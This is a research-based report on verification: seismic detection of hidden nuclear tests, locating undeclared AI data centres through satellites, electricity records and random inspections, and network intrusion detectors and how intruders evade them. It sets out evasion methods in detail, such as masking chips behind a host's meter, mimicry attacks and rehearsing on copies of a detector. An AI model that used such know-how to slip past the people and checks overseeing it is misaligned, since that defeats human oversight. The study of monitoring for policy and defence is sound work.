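For decades, monitors relied mostly on seismic waves that had passed through the deep Earth. These waves weaken little between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from their source, so a country can use them to watch a large rival from outside the rival's borders. Regional waves, which stay in the Earth's outer layers, are stronger and carry more information, but only within roughly 1,600 kilometres of the source. They are harder to interpret because each region's rock distorts them differently, so analysts have to study the region first.

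Soviet records show that nearby stations can reveal nuclear tests that distant stations miss. Western seismologists had identified most of the tests at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan from far away. When archives from Central Asian stations became available after the Soviet Union broke up, researchers found 26 more nuclear explosions at the site, most of them below a kiloton. The testers are not known to have used a cavity or masking to hide them.

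Nearer stations also reduce the benefit of a cavity, because they can record more of the rapid vibrations, which decoupling weakens less than slow ones. Calculations for a fully decoupled 1-kiloton test show slow vibrations weakened by a factor of about 70, but those at 15 a second by a factor of 30 and those at 25 a second by a factor of 10. The fastest vibrations die out before they reach distant stations, but in regions where waves travel well, nearby stations often record vibrations of up to 20 a second.

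The International Monitoring System used these improvements as it grew. Its plan includes 170 seismic stations, 80 stations that detect radioactive material, 60 that detect sound in the air and 11 that detect sound in the sea. The number of certified stations rose from three in October 2000 to 264 in February 2011. The National Research Council calculated the yields that the networks available around 2010 would detect nine times in ten and one time in ten.

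| Stations used | Yield detected 10% of the time | Yield detected 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Regional stations, within about 1,600 km | 6 tons | 20 tons |
| Distant stations, for Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America | 40 tons | 90 tons |
| Distant stations, for other regions | 90 tons | 200 tons |

These are rounded figures for ordinary explosions in stable regions, where waves travel well. In geologically active regions, the same signal could come from an explosion about four times larger. The network can therefore detect ordinary tests well below the one kiloton its designers aimed for, but it still misses very small ones. In May 1998 India announced two tests below a kiloton, but stations that had recorded a larger Indian test two days earlier detected nothing, so the announced tests were either extremely small or did not happen.

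A lower detection threshold also gives analysts more innocent events to sort. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, and about 210 exceed magnitude 3. Analysts can rule out many of them by location and depth, since an event deeper than 10 kilometres is very unlikely to be an explosion. For the rest, they compare the strength of different kinds of waves. Explosions push outwards on the surrounding rock and produce strong compression waves, while earthquakes tend to produce stronger sideways shaking.

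In the first years of the system's trial data centre, only one or two events a year needed special study. Analysts worked for months before identifying a faint 1992 event near a Russian test site as a small earthquake. Some events remain in dispute for longer, including one from 22 June 2020.

### Traces that a cavity does not muffle

A nuclear explosion also produces radioactive gases. Xenon is especially useful to monitors because it hardly reacts with anything, which makes it difficult to contain. It can seep through cracks for weeks after a test, and sensitive instruments can detect it far away. In 2012 the National Research Council described xenon detection as the biggest advance in radioactive monitoring since the 2002 study.

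Decoupling makes leaks more likely. An ordinary explosion melts the rock around it, which helps seal the gas in, whereas a decoupled explosion leaves cracks open and fills its cavity with high-pressure gas. According to the 2002 study, a decoupled explosion of 1 to 5 kilotons could release significant amounts of radioactive debris, even if its seismic signal were weak. Even ordinary tests often leaked. Russian papers report that every underground test at one Soviet site, and about half of those at another, released some radioactivity.

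Gas does not always reveal a test, because winds can carry it past the fixed stations. It can also cause false alarms. A few times a year, the network detects a gas mixture that could have come from an explosion but came from another source, such as a reactor that makes medical isotopes. A seismic signal and a gas detection are much stronger evidence together, since the gas can show that an explosion was nuclear and the seismic waves can show where it happened.

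Preparing a test also leaves traces. The evader has to dig the cavity, dispose of the excavated material, bring in equipment and keep everyone involved quiet. Satellite photographs may show the work, and satellite radar can measure small movements of the ground above it. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States about apparent South African preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert, which American intelligence had missed. The response prevented further activity at the site before there was an explosion for seismometers to detect.

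Old records can expose a test long after the event. In 1992 the New York Times reported that the Soviet Union had set off a nuclear explosion of a third of a kiloton in a Ukrainian mine in 1979. Seismologists went back to the records of an array in Norway and found the signal, at magnitude 3.3. One critic had cited the explosion as an evasive test, but the National Research Council attributes the weak signal to soft rock. If the data are kept, an evader also has to worry about detection methods developed after the test.

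### How large a test could stay hidden

The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, partly over doubts about verification. The National Academies then produced the 2002 study at the government's request and updated it in 2012. Both committees concluded that, apart from testing below the detection threshold, only decoupling and mine masking deserved serious attention.

The 2012 committee listed other ideas and explained why it expected them to fail. Around 1970, someone proposed setting off a series of explosions to imitate the waves of an earthquake. This might have deceived analysts who compared only two kinds of waves, but modern stations record many more. Very small American trials of a material meant to absorb an explosion's energy were unsuccessful. An evader could also test in rock shattered by an earlier nuclear explosion, but monitors would already know the site, and gas could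 escape through the many cracks.

The National Academy of Sciences concluded that no one could reliably use decoupling to hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons. Multiplying a detection threshold of 100 tons by a decoupling factor of 70 gives a limit of 7 kilotons, but the Academy rejected this figure because it takes the largest factor ever measured and ignores every other difficulty. An evader would need to dig the cavity secretly, predict the signal, contain the gas and get the yield right, all in the same test. Some people had claimed that 20 or even 50 kilotons could be hidden, but even with a factor of 70, a 50-kiloton test would look like 700 tons, which is well above the threshold.

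The 2012 committee looked at the problem from the evader's side. A monitor may be satisfied with a 90% chance of detection, but an evader who fears the consequences wants a low one, perhaps 10%. According to the table above, he must reduce the signal by a further factor of two to three to achieve this. He must also allow for uncertainty about the decoupling factor. Suppose he counts on a factor of 70 and tests 2.5 kilotons, expecting a signal equivalent to about 36 tons. If the factor turns out to be 15, as in the Soviet test, the signal is equivalent to 167 tons, and distant stations watching the northern continents are almost certain to detect it.

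Weapon designers have usually needed several tests, which increases the risk of detection. An evader with a 90% chance of escaping detection in each test has a 73% chance of escaping it in three tests, if the risks are independent. A state that needs only one test, perhaps to check that its first design works, avoids this added risk.

The 2012 committee concluded that across most of the northern continents, an evader would have to keep a test below one kiloton to hold the risk of detection to 10% or less. It considered evasion credible below "a few kilotons" worldwide, but only up to a few hundred tons in the best-monitored places. It thought Russia and China were the most likely to succeed because they have the most testing experience among the states that might try.

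Nobody has checked these limits against a real attempt at evasion. The known decoupled tests were experiments by the two countries with the most experience, and a successful secret test would not appear in the record. The measurements do show that a cavity can greatly weaken the seismic signal of a small test. To get this, the evader has to dig a larger cavity for a larger yield, accept a higher risk of leaking gas, and keep the test small.

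### Whether a small test is worth hiding

The strongest critics of the 2012 study were people who had run parts of the American weapons programme. Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, considered it much better than the 2002 study. Robinson, who had directed Sandia National Laboratories and led the American delegation at testing talks with the Soviet Union, welcomed the new limit of "a few kilotons" as closer to American intelligence estimates. But he concluded that if other states can test below that limit without detection while the United States obeys the ban completely, only they can check that their weapons still work.

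He also thought the study paid too much attention to known test sites, since an evader would choose somewhere far from American sensors. This is a fair objection to the lowest limits, which apply only to well-monitored places. It is a weaker objection to the committee's general conclusion, which already allows for larger hidden tests elsewhere. Scheber, a former Pentagon official, argued that detecting an event is different from verifying a violation, especially because international inspectors cannot visit a suspected site until the treaty is in force.

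Corden defended the study the following year, though not in direct reply to these critics. He stressed that tests below the detection threshold can still be detected. A test with a 10% chance of seismic detection may still leak gas or be spotted by satellite, and because the evader cannot calculate all of those risks, it can never be certain of success. This rebuts the view that the threshold guarantees safety, but it doesn't address Robinson's complaint about a state willing to take the risk.

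How much that state would gain depends on what small tests can achieve. Robinson recalled that in 1995 the American weapons laboratories asked to keep testing below one kiloton to check the first stage of their weapons. The 2012 committee found no significant advantage in tests below one ton, although it thought they might help Russia maintain its stockpile. It accepted that somewhat larger hidden tests could help Russia develop new low-yield battlefield weapons, but it believed the United States could respond to these smaller advances without testing. It expected new kinds of strategic weapons to need several multi-kiloton tests, which monitors should detect.

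So the two sides agree that some useful tests could escape detection, but disagree about how much those tests would matter. Better sensors can reduce the size of the tests that escape, but Corden notes that governments have also raised their standard for "effective" verification, demanding the ability to detect ever smaller explosions as monitoring has improved.

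## Finding undeclared data centres from outside

Unlike a nuclear test, a training run draws power for weeks or months, so the monitor can look many times and may find the site before the run ends. The evader also has no close equivalent of decoupling, because a given set of chips needs a certain amount of electricity to do its work, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that must be removed. But the evader can put the chips where their heat and power use look ordinary, which is a form of masking. How well this works depends mainly on the size of the site and on who controls the electricity records.

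### What satellite images show

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group compiles its public database of AI data centres, three features together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators beside the building, and a nearby electrical substation.

The researchers usually start from news reports, permits and company statements, then turn to images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Images can also show roughly how much power a site uses. From the number and size of the fans on a Google building in Omaha, the researchers estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly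 the figure in a permit.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction but poor for finding data centres from scratch. Images have revealed discrepancies at two sites whose locations observers already knew. In April 2025, the builder of a large data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. In Memphis, the AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints.

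Large sites also need power lines that are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues note in their draft treaty that even public satellite images show the lines feeding aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. Since an evader might convert a smelter into a data centre, they suggest sending inspectors to all of them. Baker and colleagues recommend combining satellite and infrared images with visits to suspect sites.

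### The 10-megawatt limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, unless someone is deliberately hiding them. A site of that capacity usually needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, although the building itself may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 kilowatts nothing on the outside is distinctive.

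The evidence for the exact limit is thin. It comes from a test of Joshua Clymer's program for classifying buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test can't show where in that range detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

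Recognising data centres in a sample is also easier than searching a country for them. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 5,900 false alarms. And some large data centres lack the usual features. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips without obvious fans outside, although the design should become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

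Even if the limit is right, it still allows training runs that matter to regulators. By the earlier arithmetic, 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, in about a month, and one of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months.

### Why the search for hidden chips may fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: preventing misuse of the chips at declared sites, making sure that new chips go to such sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that the search for hidden chips will fail first as the limit falls. For the other two tasks, the monitor can check or track chips one by one, so a lower limit makes the work more expensive but not fundamentally different. When searching for hidden chips, however, the monitor must look for smaller buildings among many more candidates. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325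 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and these counts leave out the ordinary buildings that could hide a data centre.

They also cite data from Epoch AI, which had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Its coverage has since improved to an estimated 46% of global AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. In late 2026, its database covered 96 data centres, from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000. The rest of the capacity is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later.

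It is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to various other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is about 250 times the 3,900 H100s that could perform 10^26 FLOP in two years.

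A million is only a rough guess, and the underlying data are uncertain by about the same amount. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that an error corrected in April 2026 had inflated the total for "Other" owners by around a million H100-equivalents, and its *FAQ* says that Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown of those owners. A monitor therefore cannot use public records to rule out a hidden stock large enough for many forbidden runs. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

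They are also pessimistic about electricity records. A steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a chip factory, a paper mill or one of at least 137 American cryptocurrency mines, and they find nothing distinctive about a load of 100 kilowatts. Parshall is more hopeful about sites only a quarter of that size.

### Reading the electricity grid

Parshall's smallest case is a site with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the treaty draft would leave unmonitored. With cooling, it would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as about 20 American households. That would be highly unusual for a home, so the monitor can concentrate on commercial and industrial meters. About 85% of American commercial meters already record use every hour or every 15 minutes.

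About 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, which is too many to visit. But most businesses use much more power during the day than at night, while a training site runs around the clock. Engineers measure this with the load factor, which is average power use divided by peak use. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, and a training site's is close to 1. In a sample of 796 measured buildings, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.

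If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, the monitor would have about 7,000 to visit. The real number could be much higher, because the sample is mostly university and public buildings and includes few of the cold stores and telephone exchanges that also run day and night. Even so, the load factor explains much of the disagreement with Koopmanschap and Barten, because many customers use as much power as a small training site but far fewer use it as steadily. An evader could imitate a business by running only half the time, but would then need twice as many chips to do the same work.

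Someone who bypasses the meter can still leave a trace further up the grid. The electricity entering a local line must equal what its customers use plus losses along the way. If the customers' meter readings plus the expected losses add up to less than what entered, the difference may be an unmetered load. Engineers call this comparison an energy balance. Using data from the California Institute of Technology campus, Parshall found that the unexplained variation in such a balance was about 4 to 5 kilowatts, so a 26-kilowatt load switching on would stand out clearly.

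Detection becomes much harder without a balance and further from the site. Parshall added the power use of real AI jobs to recordings from the campus and ran a program that looked for a sudden rise. At the main meter of one building, the program detected the switch-on at least 98% of the time, with up to 2.5 false alarms a week. On the main campus supply, which carried about 20 times as much power, it raised alarms no more often than when there was nothing to find.

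The false alarms would be a serious problem on a national scale, because the United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines and one false alarm a day on each would add up to 6 million a month. Standard statistics can also badly underestimate how many to expect. In another set of recordings, a textbook method should have produced false alarms in about 0.1 of 120 hours, but it produced them in between 37 and 110 because the background changed from hour to hour. Parshall's case for finding small sites therefore depends mostly on customers' own meters, and nobody has yet measured how well the more sensitive methods would work across a whole grid.

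### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

A hidden data centre is harder to find when it sits inside a factory or other large business and draws power through that business's meter, because the host's own power use masks that of the chips. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden site, since the increase would otherwise be noticeable. He estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips. Under this assumption, investigators can use meter readings to narrow the search to those sites, but not to decide which of them to inspect.

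The monitor can then visit candidates at random. Suppose n of the N candidates hide a site. A single visit goes to an innocent host with probability 1 − n/N, and k visits all go to innocent hosts with probability (1 − n/N)^k. So

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

Parshall calculates that an evader needs about 130 of these small sites to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years, assuming distributed training works at this scale. (This is about half as many chips as in the 3,900-chip estimate, because Parshall assumes faster, less precise arithmetic.) Only one candidate in 1,800 is then an evader's site, but the monitor needs to find just one. A thousand visits give a 42% chance of finding one, and about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year for two years, give a 95% chance.

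Parshall's own figure is slightly lower because inspectors in that calculation never visit the same host twice. The difference is larger for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs only 13 sites. The formula above gives about 27,000 visits a year, and Parshall's version gives 24,000.

| Size of run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Visits a year for a 95% chance | If half of visits to guilty hosts fail | If the monitor does not know the size of the sites |
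|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 5,300 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 530 | 800 |

A monitor needs fewer inspections to catch a larger run, because the run uses more sites and each one is another chance to find something. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A monitor with that capacity could probably catch runs of 10^26 FLOP even if half its visits to guilty hosts found nothing, but it might miss a run of 10^25 FLOP.

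On Parshall's assumptions, two of the small sites could complete a run just above the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP within two years. The monitor would have to visit more than three-quarters of the candidates, or about 91,000 a year, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Random inspection is therefore a realistic way to enforce California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it would be very expensive for the treaty's limit.

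Using larger sites doesn't help the evader much. A site with 2,048 chips draws about 3.3 megawatts, which may be too little for satellites to detect. But fewer than 1,000 American businesses are big enough to hide it, so the monitor needs only about 330 visits a year, even if the run uses a single site. For a run of 10^27 FLOP at one site, Parshall finds only about fifty possible hosts, all in well-documented industries such as oil refining and steelmaking. Where the monitor can use electricity records, it can find many of the sites below 10 megawatts that satellites miss.

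### What the inspection figures assume

Most of these figures assume that an inspector who visits the right host always finds the chips, but the evader might move them before the visit or disguise them as ordinary servers. If visits to the right host fail half the time, independently of each other, the monitor usually needs twice as many visits. However, a site that escapes notice once will probably escape again, so repeat visits may achieve less than this calculation suggests. If a site is perfectly hidden, no number of visits will reveal it.

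The figures also assume that the monitor notices every hidden site that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. Parshall tested this with a simple program that flagged customers whose monthly use rose by at least 20% and stayed higher for six months. It missed 17% to 26% of the sites it should have caught. If inspectors also had to search for the missed sites by random visits, the number of visits would roughly double. Better programs might avoid this, but nobody has measured their error rates.

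More efficient chips will make the search harder. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that the computation a chip performs per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a site that needs 26 kilowatts today would need only about 10 kilowatts in two years for the same computing capacity, and many more businesses could hide it.

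Finding one of the 131 sites removes less than 1% of the evader's chips, unless the evidence there leads to the others. It might well, since the sites have to exchange results and share suppliers or technicians. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs about one hands-on repair a year. The owners of all 131 host sites would also have to keep quiet.

### Stolen power in British Columbia

Electricity companies have found large numbers of hidden loads of about this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from BC Hydro, the provincial utility, or 1.6% of its sales. Parshall estimates from police records that the lighting at each site used 20 to 32 kilowatts, which would mean 3,000 to 4,800 sites. Allowing for fans and cooling would lower that to 1,200 to 1,700. Before it installed smart meters, BC Hydro recorded only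 430 to 594 thefts a year.

The utility then installed smart meters for its customers and used 9,116 measuring points on its own network, many of them already in place, to compare the power entering each local line with the power customers' meters recorded. Analysts ranked the discrepancies, and investigators confirmed thefts on site before calling the police. BC Hydro says its smart-meter programme cut theft by more than 80%, although an opposition politician disputed its figures. The comparison can explain little of the early decline, because theft had been falling since 2012 and the utility began adding the network measurements to its theft detection only in late 2014.

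BC Hydro's experience is good evidence that a utility with trusted equipment can find thousands of small sites, given several years. It is weaker evidence that a utility could find an evader who pays for electricity. An energy balance reveals only electricity that no meter records, so it would not reveal chips that draw power through a host's meter. BC Hydro also had a strong reason to look, because the growers were costing it about C$100 million a year. A utility would not have that reason to look for a training site that pays for its power, so a regulator would have to order the search.

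Other utilities have looked for unusual customers as well as missing power. According to court filings, Sacramento's utility gave police lists of homes that used more than about 3.8 kilowatts on average, a seventh of what a 16-chip site would draw. The practice led to a lawsuit. In 2024 the Spanish company Endesa carried out about 428,000 inspections and found some 71,000 cases of fraud. A monitor making 24,000 visits a year would need far fewer inspections, but each would take much longer, because searching a factory for servers is slower than checking a meter. Endesa's inspectors also found fraud on about one visit in six. If 13 sites were hidden among 235,000 candidates, a monitor's inspectors would find one in about every 18,000 random visits, and might have trouble staying alert.

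China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is a less encouraging precedent. In 2021 the authorities closed mines and told officials to look for abnormal electricity use. Data that Cambridge researchers collected from groups of miners showed almost no Bitcoin mining in China that August, but 22% of the world total there in September. The researchers concluded that a good deal of mining had continued in secret. Mining was easier to keep going than a coordinated training run would be, because miners can work independently of one another. Still, it shows that hidden computing can survive a crackdown by a government with access to the grid's records.

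### When a state is the evader

Parshall's results apply to a government searching its own territory with meters it trusts. In a treaty between rivals, the evader may be the government that controls those meters, and it could withhold or falsify the readings. The other government can use satellites without permission, but they may miss smaller sites. Parshall's answer to Koopmanschap and Barten is therefore much stronger when the evader is a company hiding from its own government than when it is a state hiding from another state.

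A state could also generate its own electricity, a possibility Parshall leaves aside. Scher and Thiergart think large-scale secret generation may be possible, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Power plants can also be conspicuous, as the gas turbines in Memphis were. But if a state avoided the grid, the monitor would have no electricity records and would have to rely on images, informants and inspections. Sensors that pick up noise or vibration from cooling equipment could help confirm that a suspected site is a data centre, but they have to be nearby, so they are little use for finding undeclared sites.

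*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could hide a training site with 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. Companies have put small data centres under water, mainly because seawater cools them cheaply. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% of the servers failed. It used about 240 kilowatts, whereas the hypothetical training site would need 150 to 200 megawatts.

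Teague and colleagues think power and cooling would be manageable at a sealed underwater site, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians on land can replace a part or reconnect a cable, but underwater operators would have to raise the site to the surface or install a lot of spare equipment. Only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than cost or speed would have much reason to try.

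Once the site was running, it would be difficult to detect. In most coastal waters, currents would disperse the heat until natural temperature changes masked it. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of electrical equipment, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

Building the site would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables the site needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help find one that has stopped doing so. Relatively few shipyards can build the pressure vessels, and satellites can watch those too. A state that finished the work before monitoring began would avoid this risk, although ships returning for repairs might still reveal the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that an evader would find it easier to hide a data centre underground or in an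 ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention.

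## Network intrusion: attacks that look like ordinary traffic

Anyone who hides a data centre has to build it first, and may lose the whole investment if a monitor finds it. An intruder who fails to get into a computer network usually loses only a few seconds, and can try again from another address. The history of network intrusion therefore shows how well detection works against evaders who lose little when they fail.

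### What each kind of detector assumes

A signature detector looks for known attacks, while an anomaly detector flags departures from normal activity. A signature detector's alarm identifies the attack, so the monitor knows what to do next. But it works only if the evader reuses an attack that somebody has already studied. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, call evading signature detectors "child's play", because slightly varying the attack is usually enough.

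An anomaly detector can catch a new attack as long as the attack looks different from normal activity and the detector was trained on records free of attacks. If an intruder was already inside the network during training, his activity becomes part of what the detector treats as normal.

Either kind of detector can watch network traffic, or run on a single machine and watch its programs. A network detector covers many machines, but it has to predict how each one will handle the traffic it receives.

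### Two readings of the same traffic

Computers send long messages in pieces, and the receiving machine puts the pieces back together. Internet standards leave some unusual cases undefined, so two machines can assemble the same pieces into different messages. An evader can therefore send traffic that looks harmless when the detector assembles it but becomes an attack when the destination does.

In *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* (1998), Ptacek and Newsham tested this idea and related ones on four of the most popular network detectors. They found all four vulnerable to every class of attack they tried. They argued that the basic design was at fault, because the traffic alone doesn't contain enough information to show what the receiving machine will do with it.

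Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed removing the ambiguity before inspection. Their normaliser is a device that sits in the path of incoming traffic and rewrites anything a machine could read in two ways, so that only one reading is left. They found more than 70 such corrections, and their prototype could handle about 100,000 packets of data a second. However, the normaliser interferes with everyone's traffic, which can break legitimate connections. Attackers can also target the normaliser itself, and after a restart it has no record of the connections already under way.

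Treating ambiguous traffic as a sign of evasion would be simpler but would produce many false alarms because, as *Network Intrusion Detection* points out, real networks carry a good deal of strange but harmless traffic. Even a correct alarm would show only that an attack might be happening, not which one.

Some detectors now let the monitor list the operating system of each protected machine, and then assemble traffic the way that system does. This works as long as the detector's information about each system is correct. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, tested three widely used detectors, Snort, Suricata and Zeek, and found that all three still assembled some traffic differently from the machines they protected. Snort and Suricata relied on surveys of operating systems from 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux had since changed some of their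 behaviour. As far as Aubard and colleagues know, nobody had checked since 1998 whether detectors assembled traffic the same way as the machines they protected.

A sensor on the protected machine avoids the problem, because it can observe what the machine does. It can also inspect messages that were encrypted in transit. However, every machine needs its own sensor, which uses some of the machine's capacity.

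### Mimicry, and practising on a copy

Even with a sensor on the machine, an evader can try to imitate the normal behaviour of the program he has taken over. Wagner and Soto studied this with pH, a detector modelled on the immune system. Programs request services from the operating system, such as opening a file. While the machine is free of attacks, pH records every sequence of six consecutive requests it observes. It then counts any unrecorded sequence as an anomaly and raises an alarm when there are enough anomalies.

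Wagner and Soto assumed that the evader knows how the detector works, since the code of any popular product is likely to leak. They also assumed that he can roughly reconstruct the detector's record of normal behaviour by examining similar machines, because the same software behaves much the same wherever it runs. He can then use his own computer to search for a version of his attack that the detector would accept.

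An evader is much less likely to be caught if he can test attacks on an exact copy of the detector. Suppose one attack design in 20 gets past the detector. If he tests designs on the real network, he sets off an average of 19 alarms before the first success. With a copy, he makes those failed attempts in private, and the monitor receives no alarms.

Wagner and Soto took an existing attack on a file-transfer program and searched for a way to carry it out without producing a single anomaly. There was no such way for the original attack, so they dropped several steps, including the one that gives the intruder live control of the machine, and substituted a fixed action that was also harmful. After a few hours of searching, they found an undetectable sequence for this reduced version, so the detector would have limited the attack but not prevented it.

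They acknowledged that their testing was limited. They checked the sequence against a stored record of normal behaviour, but never ran the attack on a protected machine. They used one attack, one vulnerable program and one detector, and did not measure how accurately an outsider could reconstruct the record on a real target. They also assumed that the evader could take control of the program undetected. The experiment therefore shows that mimicry is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

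They advised designers to examine the content of each request as well as its type, and to keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. This gives an attacker less room to imitate normal behaviour, but it also causes more false alarms when an innocent program does something new.

### Slow scans and the sum of weak evidence

Before breaking in, intruders often scan a network, trying many addresses to find machines with weaknesses. Early detectors counted how many addresses each outside source contacted within a set period. An evader who knew the length of that period could scan slowly enough to stay below the alarm threshold. This is the same trick as spreading a violation over four days to get past the hypothetical sensor.

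Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, found a way to add up the evidence of a scan however slow or fast it is. Their method relies on failed connections. Someone scanning a network doesn't know which addresses have machines behind them, so most of his attempts fail, whereas legitimate users usually know which address they want.

Suppose that 80% of an honest visitor's first connections to new addresses succeed, but only 20% of a scanner's do. Each failure is then four times as likely to come from a scanner, and each success four times as likely to come from an honest visitor. The monitor gives every source a score of 1, multiplies it by 4 after each failure and divides it by 4 after each success:

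score = 4^(failures − successes).

The score measures how much more likely the results would be if the source were a scanner than if it were an honest visitor. To catch 99% of scanners with a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, and clears the source when it falls to 1/99. The alarm is raised once failures outnumber successes by four, which brings the score to 4⁴ = 256, since a lead of three brings it only to 4³ = 64. A scanner fails four times in a row 41% of the time, and an honest visitor 0.16% of the time. In theory, the test needs about 5.4 attempts on average to identify a scanner, whether those attempts take a second or several hours.

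The researchers tried the test on a day of traffic from each of two laboratories in Berkeley, California, and compared the test with Snort and Bro (now called Zeek). They left out worms and some traffic that the laboratories' firewalls already blocked.

| | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory** | | | |
| Scanners caught | 96% | 15% | 13% |
| Alarms that were correct | 96% | 100% | 62% |
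| Average addresses contacted before the alarm | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |
| **International Computer Science Institute** | | | |
| Scanners caught | 99% | 3% | 3% |
| Alarms that were correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average addresses contacted before the alarm | 4.1 | 36.9 | 6.0 |

This comparison favors the sequential test. Of the 813 scanners at the larger laboratory, Bro had flagged only 121. Jung and colleagues classed the other 692 as scanners because so many of their connections failed, which is the same property that the sequential test measures, and they admit that this reasoning is nearly circular. The 121 scanners that Bro had flagged allow a fairer comparison with Snort. The sequential test caught all of them, and Snort caught 63. The sequential test also needed far fewer connection attempts than Bro to flag a scanner, and that result doesn't depend on the other 692.

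An evader can still get past the test by spreading a scan across many sources, because the test scores each source separately. An evader could also mix ordinary, successful connections with the probes. Failed connections are also weaker evidence on some networks than on others. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) note that machines come and go on many modern networks, so an honest visitor may try to reach one that is no longer there.

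At the larger laboratory, the test flagged nearly 14,000 sources in a single day when the researchers included worms and the other traffic they had left out of the comparison. The laboratory blocked scanners automatically, but its system could not handle thousands of new blocks a day.

Blocking helped to delay intruders. The laboratory reported that when its blocking system failed, an intruder usually took over one of the laboratory's machines within hours, compared with days or weeks when the system was working. But delay is of limited use against someone who can keep trying. If a detector stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an evader has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. Blocking is also unlikely to deter someone scanning the network, because each failure carries almost no penalty.

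### Why laboratory results can mislead

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators used so few of the many machine-learning anomaly detectors that researchers had published. Their paper, *Outside the Closed World*, argues that intrusion detection is a poor match for what machine learning does well.

Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from many unwanted and ordinary emails. A pure anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and must treat everything else as suspicious. This makes sense only if the examples cover nearly everything normal, and on a network they rarely do. The mix of programs and the number and size of connections can change greatly from one hour to the next, even when nobody is attacking. This variety gives an attacker many normal patterns to imitate, and it keeps producing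 innocent traffic that the detector has never encountered.

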